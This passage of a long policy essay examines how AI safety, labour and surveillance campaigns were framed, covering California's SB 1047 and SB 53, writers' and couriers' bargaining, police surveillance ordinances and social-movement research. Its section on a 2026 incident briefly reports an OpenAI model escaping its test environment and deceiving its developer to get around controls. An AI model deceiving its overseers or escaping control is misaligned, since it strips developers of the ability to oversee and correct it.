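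That gives the two groups of researchers a reason to cooperate that neither had in 2023. It also shows a drawback of describing catastrophic risk in the language of security. Doing so protects funding under a hostile government, but it ties the research to ministries with little interest in who is harmed by ordinary software.

### After the Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI model's escape in the summer of 2026 was close to what supporters of SB 1047 had warned about. SB 53 was in force, but it is unclear whether the law required a report.

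SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and loss of control, count only if somebody is killed or injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The model in the Hugging Face incident did act deceptively, so whether the incident is of the fourth kind depends on whom the model deceived, what the test was for and how much the risk rose.

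SB 1047 would have been easier to apply. Its list of reportable incidents included a model acting on its own initiative and a critical failure of technical controls, provided that the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The narrower definition was one of the concessions Wiener made in September 2025, when he limited some categories to events that actually caused harm.

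The attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 cited the incident, but they relied mainly on consumer protection law, not a frontier statute. Senator Maria Cantwell's plan from the same month, which includes continuous independent testing, is closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. The timing suggests that the incident helped, but the public already supported such rules. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, taken before the details came out, 84 percent agreed that losing control of AI was a serious risk that Congress should address. The incident gave politicians the example they had lacked when Newsom asked for "empirical evidence".

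### Do frontier rules favour large companies?

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that SB 1047 would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" in a competitive industry. Such critics often add that the biggest developers benefit from talk of catastrophe, because it makes their products sound powerful and leads to rules that only they can afford to follow. Lofgren objected to the effect on open models, which anyone can download and adapt. She argued that if the original developers were liable for what others did with these models, they would stop releasing them, and the start-ups that depend on them would suffer.

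Wiener replied that the bill exempted anyone who spent less than $100 million on a model, and that the shutdown duty ended once a model had left the developer's control. Anyone who spent more than $10 million adapting a model would take over responsibility for it. His reply addresses the objection about shutdown better than the one about liability, since the original developer would still have been responsible for cheaper adaptations.

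The companies' behaviour also fits the theory poorly. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which is hard to explain if the bill protected market leaders. Anthropic did support SB 53, whose duties it already met, but Amodei said he valued the distinction between large and small companies because "we don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of" doing so. A threshold high enough to satisfy start-ups will miss a dangerous model from one of them, a problem Newsom had identified when he vetoed SB 1047. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need another law.

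### Age checks

Rules for children have a different side effect. They can lead to age checks that reduce privacy, a conflict that the suits against OpenAI had exposed. The GUARD Act would require companies to verify the age of every user, including adults, by a method stronger than asking for a date of birth. The EFF opposes the bill as a surveillance measure because people would have to provide an identity document or a face scan before talking to a chatbot, perhaps about their health or marriage.

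Supporters of age checks answer that shops and cinemas also check ages, and that a company can delete the proof of age once it has seen it. But cinemas don't keep records of what customers tell them in confidence, and users have to trust the company to delete the proof.

SB 243 avoids the problem by protecting only users whom the company knows to be minors, which gives the company a reason not to find out. Newsom signed a partial remedy the same day, Assemblywoman Buffy Wicks's AB 1043. From January 2027, whoever sets up a phone or computer will have to enter the user's age, and the operating system will pass an age bracket, such as 13 to 15, to apps that ask for it. A company that receives this signal counts as knowing the user's age range, so it can no longer claim under SB 243 that it didn't know. Apps receive no identity documents or face scans, but nobody checks the age, so a child who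 sets up a device alone can enter a false one.

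## Collective rights: bargaining, community approval and control over data

Age checks, consent forms and rights to an explanation deal with one person at a time. A parent signs a release for a child's faceprint, or a rejected applicant asks how the software affected the outcome. Under the collective-rights frame, the injured party is a group that wants a say in decisions about the technology. A warehouse crew may object to software that sets the pace of work even if every member agreed to it on the first day, because nobody who needed the job would have refused.

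### Regan and the lie detector

In *Legislating Privacy* (1995), the American political scientist Priscilla Regan made the classic argument that privacy campaigners lose by presenting privacy as an individual interest. She studied how Congress dealt with computerised databases, wiretapping and polygraphs. Appeals to privacy helped put all three on the agenda, but bills took years or decades to pass, and Regan describes the results as unbalanced compromises that favoured organisations with a stake in the technology.

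Regan's explanation is that legislators weighed one person's wish to be left alone against shared benefits such as cheaper government, less crime or honest employees. The agencies, police forces and employers were organised, while the people losing a little privacy were scattered. The Privacy Act of 1974, for instance, left agencies a broad right to share records for a "routine use" and created a temporary study commission instead of the proposed permanent privacy board. The National Academies' *Engaging Privacy and Information Technology in a Digital Age* (2007), which draws on Regan, adds that efficiency became the main test of policy over the next decade, and that many supposed privacy laws helped to make routine data practices seem normal.

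Regan wanted campaigners to argue that privacy is valuable to society. Nearly everybody wants some of it, and democracy depends on people being able to meet and vote unobserved. It is also hard for one person to protect alone. A driver who turns down a tracking device that would cut her insurance bill keeps her privacy only until most other drivers accept one, because insurers then start to wonder whether she is hiding something.

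The polygraph campaign fits this argument best. Members of Congress had criticised lie-detector tests at work since the 1960s as an intrusion into people's thoughts, but their bills kept failing. In 1983 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported little scientific evidence for using the tests to screen staff. By the mid-1980s employers were giving about two million tests a year. Unions argued that the issue was fair treatment at work, and in 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act.

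The Act forbids most private employers from even suggesting a test. A right to refuse would have done little, because an applicant who refuses when others agree looks guilty. The exemptions follow the pattern Regan describes. Congress exempted all government employers and let some security firms and drug companies continue testing applicants. Other employers may still test staff whom they reasonably suspect of theft.

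The new argument probably helped, but unions also brought lobbyists and votes, and the evidence on accuracy arrived in the same years. One campaign isn't enough to separate these causes. The Act protected workers as a group by giving each of them the same right, but it gave them no say over what employers would use instead of polygraphs.

### Bargaining over AI

Arrangements that do give a group a say differ a great deal in what it can actually do.

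| Power | What the group can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Find out about a decision | Hollywood writers, when a studio licenses their scripts for AI training |
| Consultation | Object before the decision | Couriers' representatives under new EU rules |
| Bargaining | Refuse to work until both sides agree | Hollywood writers in 2023 |
| Approval | Hold up a system until the group agrees or an arbitrator decides | German works councils, over equipment that can monitor staff |

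German employees elect works councils, which have had this power since 1972. In the United States, workers depend on a union contract, and only about one in ten belongs to a union.

The best-known American contract on AI belongs to the Writers Guild of America, the union for film and television writers. Its members struck for nearly five months in 2023 over pay, staffing and AI, then approved the contract with 99 percent in favour, according to LPM's *Writers union votes to ratify contract ending one of Hollywood's longest strikes* (2023). The contract bars studios from treating AI as a writer or its output as source material, so a studio can't give someone a chatbot's draft and pay the lower rate for a rewrite. Studios must disclose any AI-generated text they give to writers. Writers may use AI with the studio's consent, but a studio can't require them to.

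Writers got these terms without having to prove an injury, and without a legislature having to define AI discrimination or catastrophic risk. But the contract left open the large question of whether studios may use scripts to train AI. The two sides could not agree, so the guild only reserved its right to argue that studios may not.

The Writers Guild of America made modest progress on AI training in 2026. Its *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (the MBA is the industry-wide contract) describes a requirement that companies notify the guild in writing when they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers, but it can't block the deal. The negotiations focused mainly on the union's health fund, whose network costs had risen 13 percent a year since 2019, and the guild won contributions worth at least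 $321 million.

There was no strike this time. Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract* reports that about 90 percent of voters approved the contract, but only 4,738 of more than 11,000 members voted, compared with about 9,000 in 2023. In bargaining, a union has to weigh AI protections against everything else it needs. The contract runs until May 2030, a long time to wait for another chance to negotiate about AI.

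### Couriers and the Platform Work Directive

Couriers and drivers who work through apps usually have less bargaining power than employees because the companies treat them as self-employed. In much of Europe, the self-employed have no minimum wage or works council, and they may break competition law if they agree on prices together. Disputes about couriers' legal status therefore also affect whether they can act as a group.

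The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, presumes that people are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. It also bars platforms from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state and requires them to explain how automated systems assess workers. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, add that under the directive only a human may suspend or fire someone, and that a platform must consult workers' representatives before changing its systems and give workers a private channel to talk to one another. The channel is a practical collective right because couriers who never share a workplace have trouble finding one another.

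Consultation still leaves the decision with the company. Few of the EU's roughly 43 million platform workers can use even these new rules yet, because only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia put the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws on employment status. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some of the late countries will use the change to weaken their existing labour law.

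Germany had not published a draft by the start of December. *A window of opportunity at risk* argues that the German debate has narrowed to who counts as an employee, although the directive's rules on algorithms and on involving unions and employers' associations matter too. Even employee status may not resolve much. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) describe how subcontracting in German food delivery can leave riders with an employer on paper while another company's app directs their work. They support a proposal from the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, to make platforms employ riders directly.

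### Do councils ever refuse?

Residents' nearest equivalent to workers' collective bargaining is a local ordinance that requires the police to get the elected council's approval before acquiring or using surveillance technology. The ACLU began a national campaign for such ordinances in 2016. Under its model ordinance, approval is mandatory and councils should give public input "significant weight" (ACLU, 2024). Most such ordinances require a report on the likely impact and a written policy for each technology, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a study by NACDL, an association of American criminal defence lawyers. In November 2026 the aldermen of Milford, Connecticut, unanimously adopted an approval rule for expansions of surveillance, Crow's Nest reported.

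The EFF promotes these laws as a way for communities to say "no" outright. There is little evidence on how often they do. Southerland's *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance* examines four places with some form of the law, using records and interviews up to early 2022. Seattle's council had approved eight police technologies and rejected none of those it had reviewed. A working group of residents and advocates had asked the council to cut the time police could keep licence plate records from 90 days to 45, because the patrol cameras could scan 37,000 plates in a day, but the council kept the 90-day limit.

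Oakland's privacy commission had more success. While reviewing a crime analysis tool, its members discovered that the tool could also predict crime. They proposed a ban on predictive policing and biometric surveillance, and the city council adopted it in January 2021. The commission also objected to a $75,000 grant for cameras on private property in Chinatown. The grant's backers withdrew the proposal before the council voted, and the money went to street lighting.

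Refusals therefore tend to come as bans on a whole class of technology or as proposals that never reach a vote. Nobody can count the purchases that police departments drop because they expect opposition, so a record of approvals may understate the ordinances' effect. But Southerland found little evidence that, apart from the bans, the ordinances had stopped surveillance technology. Even San Francisco's face recognition ban did not come out of a review, because the city adopted it in the same ordinance that set up its approval process.

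Some opponents of police surveillance reject the approach entirely. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a Los Angeles group, argues that oversight does not meaningfully change such systems and that activists should work to abolish them. A vote can even help the police, who can answer later complaints by saying that the public approved. Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum made a similar argument about fixing bias, though there it is an accuracy score, rather than a vote, that makes the technology seem respectable.

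The wave of cancelled contracts for licence plate cameras shows that councils can refuse them, but the cancellations came after years of approvals and depended heavily on scandal. San Diego's council, one of those that cancelled, had approved its plate readers in 2023 against its own privacy board's advice.

### Data that belongs to a people

Individual consent can fail a group even when researchers obtain it from every participant. In the 1990s, Arizona State University researchers took blood from members of the Havasupai, a tribe in the Grand Canyon, who understood that the study was about diabetes. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The migration research conflicted with the tribe's account of its origins and concerned all its members, including those who gave no blood. The university settled in 2010, paying $700,000 to 41 people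 and returning the samples.

The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are an attempt to state what such a group is owed. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, wrote them partly in response to the FAIR principles, under which scientists try to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Data that follows the FAIR principles is easy to share, but the people it describes may not want it shared. "Authority to control" means that Indigenous peoples decide, through their own governing bodies, how others collect and use data about them.

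These principles have no legal force of their own, so a group has to write them into contracts. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, had already done something similar. In 2018 it asked people to read sentences aloud in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and about 2,500 of them recorded some 310 hours in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition software. It releases data and tools under what it calls a *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licence, which treats Te Hiku as a guardian rather than an owner and permits uses that benefit Māori. It has declined to sell recordings to an American company.

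Te Hiku's licence binds only those who accept it. OpenAI trained its speech recognition model Whisper, released in 2022, on more than 1,300 hours of Māori speech. Te Hiku objected but could not invoke the licence, because OpenAI had never signed it. Copyright belongs to whoever made each recording and privacy law protects each speaker, so neither gives a people a right over its language.

### Collective complaints in individual form

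Groups that lack a collective claim often go to court with an individual one. In Italy, Deliveroo riders chose their shifts each week, and those with better scores chose first. A rider who failed to cancel a shift at least 24 hours ahead lost points for reliability, whatever the reason. Riders who missed a shift to strike could therefore expect worse shifts afterwards.

Three unions sued in Bologna. The riders were officially self-employed, which made the usual labour claims, such as an attack on the right to strike, harder to bring. The unions used discrimination law instead, arguing that a person's union commitment counts as a protected belief. Italian law also lets unions bring such a case on behalf of a group without naming a victim. The court agreed with the unions on 31 December 2020, holding that the software discriminated by treating all absences alike. Simet and Bacciarelli note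 that it penalised sick riders as well as strikers.

The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and publicise the ruling. Deliveroo had already stopped using the booking system, and the order did not require the company to consult anyone about the next one. The unions won by framing the harm as discrimination, but the remedy under that framing was compensation and an end to the unequal treatment.

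With help from the App Drivers and Couriers Union, British drivers for Uber and the Indian company Ola sued in Amsterdam, where both companies had European offices, to obtain their personal data under the GDPR. They planned to pool the records to work out what drivers really earned and bargain over it. The companies called this an abuse of the law. A district court rejected that objection in March 2021 but granted only part of the drivers' request, partly to protect passengers, whose ratings it would release only anonymously.

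In April 2023 an appeal court went much further. It ordered Ola to explain the scores it used to assess fraud and earnings, and found that Uber had dismissed some drivers through what amounted to an automated decision, in which human staff played little more than a symbolic part. A court later made Uber pay €584,000 in penalties for not complying fully. The drivers gained information about themselves that is useful in negotiations, but they did not gain a right to negotiate.

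Individual claims can also grow into large cases. In 2020 the French human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority, which leads on Uber in the EU, has since issued three fines that grew out of these complaints: €10 million and €290 million in 2024, and €825 million in August 2026 for suspending drivers automatically without proper human review. Uber is appealing against the latest fine and told the Associated Press that the authority had "examined historic policies that were discontinued years ago" (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026).

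The fines come to more than €1.1 billion, and none of the money goes to the drivers. They may still have gained, because Uber says it now reviews suspensions and no longer removes anyone permanently by software alone. Fines that large give a company a strong reason to change its system, probably stronger than any duty to consult would, but Uber designed the new procedure itself.

### Who speaks for the group?

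Someone has to exercise a collective right on the group's behalf, and choosing that person is difficult. Seattle's working group wanted to hear from people who had experienced police surveillance, but the policy document for a single technology could run to 353 pages, and the organisations involved were not paid. Those who stayed tended to be specialists. Cambridge, Massachusetts, is instead using a civic assembly to review the city's gunshot detectors and park cameras. Such assemblies usually choose their members by lottery, which makes them more representative, but the members have less time to learn the subject.

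In Oakland, the Chamber of Commerce provided the grant for cameras in Chinatown. The grant's supporters could claim to speak for shopkeepers who wanted protection, and the privacy commission for everyone the cameras would film, but the people of Chinatown had elected neither group.

Enforcement depends on what the group can do when the other side does not comply. The Writers Guild can take a studio to arbitration, and its members can strike as a last resort. Oakland's commissioners could only advise. The police did not carry out required audits of their license plate readers, and after the commission recommended a two-year halt, its best-known member, Brian Hofer, sued the city in 2021. He could sue because the ordinance lets individuals do so over violations, so a safeguard for the whole community came to depend on one person's lawsuit. The ACLU's model ordinance would bar police from using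 technology the council had not approved, but Southerland found no such provision in the four places he studied.

Some members will also disagree with the group's decision, and a collective right binds them to it, whereas an individual right would let each of them choose. When Spain presumed delivery riders to be employees in 2021, some riders demonstrated against the law because they wanted to stay self-employed. A screenwriter might be willing to sell old scripts to an AI company, and a Māori speaker might want the most accurate speech recognition available, whoever builds it.

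Collective decisions can bind people who disagree with them, which is a real drawback, but individual choices can affect other people too. If enough writers sell their scripts, the resulting software may compete with those who refused, and blood samples from some Havasupai members revealed information about the whole tribe. Voting at least gives the people affected a chance to argue first. The case for collective decisions is weakest where members can't easily leave the group or replace its leaders. This is a more serious problem for a people or a neighbourhood than for a union that holds regular elections.

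## How much framing explains: evidence from other movements

Campaigners have good reason to talk about police misuse when a council already distrusts its police. If the council then removes its cameras, the result fits the argument, but the council might have voted the same way whatever campaigners had argued. In Priscilla Regan's polygraph case and most of the AI cases, it is similarly unclear whether the frame produced the safeguard or campaigners chose the frame because the safeguard was already likely.

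Organisation and money are the most obvious alternatives to framing as an explanation. A group with staff and members can attend every hearing, however it frames the issue. Political allies matter too, since a committee chair who already wants a law does not need to be persuaded. A scandal can bring about a change that campaigners credit to their argument. Opponents can also defeat a well-framed bill by lobbying. A better description of the harm would not have made Colorado's yearly assessments cheaper for the businesses that fought them.

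Researchers disagree about how much campaigns matter. Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010) report in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* that some scholars credit movements with most important political change, while others think they rarely have much influence. Most of the evidence comes from case studies of the largest movements, which are the most likely to have mattered.

The same review divides lawmaking into getting an issue onto the agenda, writing the bill, passing it and carrying it out, and reports that protest has the most influence on the agenda. Several AI bills fit that pattern, since alarm about catastrophe or discrimination got them onto the agenda but they later lost their strongest requirements.

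### Fifteen organisations of homeless people

Cress and Snow (2000) compared 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities to find out whether diagnosing a problem and proposing a solution brought results. Snow and Robert Benford had listed both among a movement's tasks.

They recorded six yes-or-no conditions for each organisation, which Thiem lists in *Outcomes of Homeless Social Movement Organizations*: whether it was viable, used disruptive tactics, had sympathetic allies, had support from the city, explained the problem well and proposed a solution well. They also recorded four possible gains: representation in decisions, resources, rights and relief.

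Cress and Snow analysed the answers with qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding which combinations of conditions go with a result. The researcher sorts the cases into a truth table, with one row for each possible combination. The example table here uses 14 invented campaigns against licence plate cameras and only three conditions.

| Lasting organisation | Clear problem and remedy | Ally on the council | Campaigns | Result |
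|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | Won |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2 | Won |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2 | Lost |
| Yes | No | No | 1 | Lost |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2 | Lost |
| No | Yes | No | 1 | Lost |
| No | No | Yes | 0 | Unknown |
| No | No | No | 3 | Lost |

All five winning campaigns had a lasting organisation and a clear case. Only three had an ally on the council, so the researcher can drop the ally from the explanation. Campaigns needed both organisation and a clear case, because the three with a lasting organisation but no clear case lost, as did the three with a clear case but no lasting organisation.

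A clear case did nothing for groups that could not keep going. Comparing averages would have hidden this, because five of the eight campaigns with a clear case won and none of the six without one did, which makes clarity look useful for every group.

Real tables are less tidy than the invented one. If one of the three campaigns with every advantage had lost, their row would contain both wins and losses, and *QCA for Field Research* (2025) recommends using detailed knowledge of the cases to resolve such contradictions. The invented table also has an empty row, for a combination that no campaign had. TASO's *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, a briefing from a British centre that evaluates higher education programmes, calls such unobserved combinations "logical remainders".

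Cress and Snow found that viability and well-made framing of both the problem and the solution were crucial to winning gains, while the value of disruptive tactics depended on the political setting. They also found more than one route to success, a point Kolb applies to movements generally in *Protest and Opportunity*.

This is some of the best evidence that framing matters alongside organisation, but the 15 organisations could cover at most 15 of the 64 possible combinations of six yes-or-no conditions. One more city could therefore have changed the result. Organisation may also produce good framing, since a group that meets regularly has time to agree on what it wants.

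Cress and Snow also judged the quality of a frame, which Polletta and Chen (2011) summarise as being articulate, focused and coherent. Their result supports telling a council exactly what is wrong with its cameras and what to do about them. But Cress and Snow did not compare one kind of harm with another, so their result gives no reason to frame the problem as one of privacy rather than discrimination.

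### Allies and public opinion

Giugni and Yamasaki (2009), in *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, used the same method to recheck an earlier statistical study of environmental, antinuclear and peace movements in Italy, Switzerland and the United States from 1975 to 1995. They measured protest rather than framing, so their work mainly helps to weigh the rival causes.

They divided the history into 30 periods of high or low protest and recorded whether policy changed afterwards. Policy changed after 5 of the 14 high-protest periods and 6 of the 16 low-protest periods, so protest looks useless overall. The results for each movement are quite different.

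| Movement | Policy changed after high protest | Policy changed after low protest |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 3 of 4 periods | 0 of 5 |
| Antinuclear | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Peace | 1 of 6 | 5 of 7 |

The one failure after high environmental protest came in the United States in 1975–77, when public support was lower than in any of the other eight environmental periods. Military policy changed more often when protest was low. Three of those five changes followed periods between 1986 and 1993, so the end of the Cold War is a likelier explanation than the level of protest.

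The two analyses largely agreed. Protest influenced policy mainly when the movement also had allies in parliament, favourable public opinion or both, and it influenced environmental policy more easily than defence policy. If that holds for AI, then where a government treats frontier models as a matter of national security, campaigners should find it harder to change the rules on them than the rules on companion chatbots, however well they frame either issue.

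### Women on juries

American women won the constitutional right to vote in 1920, but three quarters of the states still kept them off juries, by law or in practice. Women's groups then campaigned state by state. Their campaigns are unusually useful to researchers because the groups made the same demand of many legislatures over several decades.

McCammon, Newman and colleagues (2007), in *Movement Framing and Discursive Opportunity Structures*, studied these campaigns over roughly the first half of the twentieth century. They used logistic regression to estimate how each factor changed the odds of a yes-or-no result, such as whether lawmakers broadened a jury law. Besides the campaigners' arguments, they considered prevailing legal principles, traditional beliefs about women, women's political opportunities, opponents' arguments and whether the country was at war.

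A researcher who suspects that an argument works only in some settings can include a term that multiplies the two:

log-odds of a new law = a + b × argument + c × setting + d × (argument × setting)

As an invented example, suppose that the argument and the favourable setting each count as 1 when present and 0 when absent, and that a is −3, b is 0.2, c is 0.5 and d is 1.3. In an unfavourable setting, making the argument raises the chance of a law from about 5 percent to 6 percent. In a favourable one, it raises the chance from about 8 percent to 27 percent. Almost all of the argument's effect in the favourable setting comes from d, which applies only when both are present.

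McCammon and colleagues found substantial evidence that framing's influence depended on its legal and cultural setting. There may therefore be no general answer to whether the discrimination frame works for AI. The frame probably had better prospects in Illinois, where legislators could add a clause to an existing civil rights statute, than in Texas, where they rejected liability for unequal effects alone.

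Holly McCammon's 2012 book, *The U.S. Women's Jury Movements and Strategic Adaptation*, compares 15 states. Campaigners in Wisconsin, California and Vermont won in less than ten years, while those in Colorado, Georgia and Texas took more than thirty. The average was about 22 years.

McCammon concluded that the faster movements were better at noticing why they had lost and changing what they did. When hostile lawmakers said women did not want to serve, campaigners ran surveys and letter-writing drives to prove them wrong. When an appeal to equal citizenship left some women unmoved, they argued instead that wives and mothers would bring a distinctive view to cases involving children. Groups in the slow states tended to give up or repeat themselves.

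This is a good reason to expect campaigners to improve with practice, but it makes the effect of any single argument harder to measure. An adaptable group drops arguments that fail, so the frame it is using when it wins partly reflects what legislators had already shown they would accept. The effect of persistence is hard to measure for a similar reason, since some groups may have given up because they correctly saw that their legislature would not be persuaded.

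Campaigners can also learn from defeat without changing their frame. After the veto of SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener continued to focus on catastrophic harm and changed only the remedy he proposed.

### Innocence and death sentences

The experiment by De Boef and colleagues tested only how people responded to reading about innocent prisoners, not how they would sentence someone. *The Decline of the Death Penalty and the Discovery of Innocence* (Baumgartner, De Boef and Boydstun, 2008) traces the innocence argument from newspapers to juries.

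*The Decline of the Death Penalty and the Discovery of Innocence* (Baumgartner, De Boef and Boydstun, 2008) codes the summaries of 3,939 *New York Times* stories on capital punishment from 1960 to 2005, marking which of 65 arguments each contained. It defines net tone as the number of stories in favour of the death penalty in a year minus the number against. Net tone was +36 in 1992 and −105 in 2000, when attention to wrongful convictions peaked.

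Coverage of exonerations had changed much more than the facts. Of the 123 people exonerated from death row by 2006, 76 had left before attention to innocence surged in 1999. Major newspapers ran an average of three stories on each person exonerated between 1973 and 1991, and 40 on each person exonerated between 1999 and 2005.

Baumgartner, Linn and Boydstun, in *The Decline of the Death Penalty*, a chapter on the same research, give the equation that links coverage to sentences. (Suzanna De Boef had by then become Suzanna Linn.) Leaving out a constant and adjustments for the Supreme Court's suspension of the death penalty in the 1970s, it is:

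sentences this year = 0.316 × sentences last year + 0.453 × net tone last year + 5.059 × public support last year + 0.817 × homicides last year, in thousands

Public support here means the percentage in favour minus the percentage against. Coverage swung by 141 stories between 1992 and 2000. At 0.453 fewer death sentences per story, that gives 64 fewer the next year. About a third of any change carries over into each following year, so the total effect is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.316), or 1.46, times as large, which is 93 fewer death sentences. Death sentences fell by 189, from 317 in 1996 to 128 in 2005, so by this estimate coverage accounts for about half of the drop.

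### What a time series can show

The equation uses last year's coverage to predict this year's death sentences, so it shows more than that the two rose and fell together. It also controls for homicides, public opinion and the previous level of sentencing. Baumgartner and colleagues checked whether jury decisions were influencing newspaper coverage instead. They found that past death sentences helped to predict homicides and public opinion, which biases the estimates for those two variables, but they did not find this problem with net tone.

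A time series cannot rule out a cause that nobody measured. During the same years, many states gave juries the option of life imprisonment without parole, which makes a death sentence seem less necessary. The equation has no term for that option, so if it spread as coverage turned critical, the equation would overstate the effect of coverage.

The timing also slightly weakens the argument. Death sentences began falling in 1997, before attention to innocence surged, so the surge cannot have started the decline. Press coverage may still have contributed to the early decline, because it had been shifting from victims to defendants since 1993.

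The researchers added the number of exonerations to test whether the facts, rather than the coverage, had changed jurors' minds. Exonerations had no significant effect, but the estimate for net tone fell from 0.453 to 0.361 and was significant only at the 10 percent level on a one-sided test. This version of the model covers only 32 years. Framing remains the better explanation of the two, but it is less certain than the headline figure implies.

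The claim that coverage mattered almost four times as much as homicides needs similar care. The equation holds public opinion constant, and Baumgartner, De Boef and Boydstun report in the opinion chapter of *The Discovery of Innocence* that homicide rates strongly affect support for the death penalty. Some of the influence of crime therefore reaches juries through opinion, as does some of the influence of coverage, and the comparison leaves out both.

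Their study is still stronger evidence than the AI cases can provide, because it follows one kind of decision for 45 years and includes the main rival explanations. But it is about jurors, who decide one case at a time, without the lobbyists and budgets that legislatures face when writing rules.

### Why the AI cases cannot be separated yet

Only three major state bills on frontier models have reached a governor: SB 1047, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Three cases are too few to distinguish statistically among four rival explanations, especially when two of the bills copied much of their text from the same source. There are barely more laws on algorithmic discrimination.

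The cases also changed in several ways at once. Between the Senate's vote against a ban on state AI laws in July 2025 and the end of 2026, the White House threatened to sue states, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, and companies began to spend heavily on elections. A researcher who compared laws from before and after any one of these events could not separate its effect from the effects of the others.

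Frames also rarely appear alone. San Francisco's ban and the states' suits against OpenAI each combined several. Survey experiments can test frames separately, but only on members of the public.

### A study of council debates

Licence plate cameras are a better case to study because thousands of local governments have bought much the same product and regularly have to decide whether to renew it. Their public debates are recorded in minutes and often on video.

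A researcher could collect every scheduled renewal of a Flock contract over two or three years, including those that passed without comment. The published lists of cities that dropped Flock would not be enough, because they omit the councils that heard the same arguments and kept the cameras. Two people who did not know the results would then code each speech for its frame, or mix of frames, and for the remedy the speaker wanted. The researcher would report how often the two agreed.

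The rival causes need measuring as well.

| What to record | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Groups that sent speakers, with their staff and budgets | Organisation and money |
| Party control and councillors' earlier votes on policing | Allies who had already decided |
| Dates of local and national reports of misuse | Scandal |
| Testimony and lobbying by the police and the company | Opponents' influence |
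| Crime rates and the price of the contract | Local need and cost |

Renewal dates make the effect of scandal easier to isolate because councils usually set them when they sign, before anyone can know what the news will be. Comparing councils due to vote just before the *Washington Post* reported on officers' misuse with councils due to vote just after would give a fair estimate of the report's effect. The comparison should use the scheduled date even where a council voted early, since the early vote may have been a response to the news.

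The study should also record any limits a council placed on its cameras, as well as whether it kept them. If, among towns with similar politics and budgets, complaints about federal searches led to limits on data sharing and complaints about false alerts led to accuracy checks, that would be good evidence that a frame influences the content of a rule as well as the vote.

Speakers would still choose their arguments with their council in mind, however the arguments were coded. Random assignment would remove that problem. A national organisation could randomly give some local chapters materials about privacy and others materials about racial error, and ask them all to seek the same vote. If 20 percent of councils restricted the cameras after one message and 30 percent after the other, the experiment would need about 290 towns in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference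 at the usual 5 percent significance level.

Enough towns have plate cameras to do this, but a campaign would have to give half its chapters an argument it might think is weaker. People in different towns would also read the same national news, and perhaps each other's leaflets, which would blur the difference between the groups. The results might not carry over to frontier models, because town councils don't write the rules for their developers, who also have far more money to spend on lobbying.
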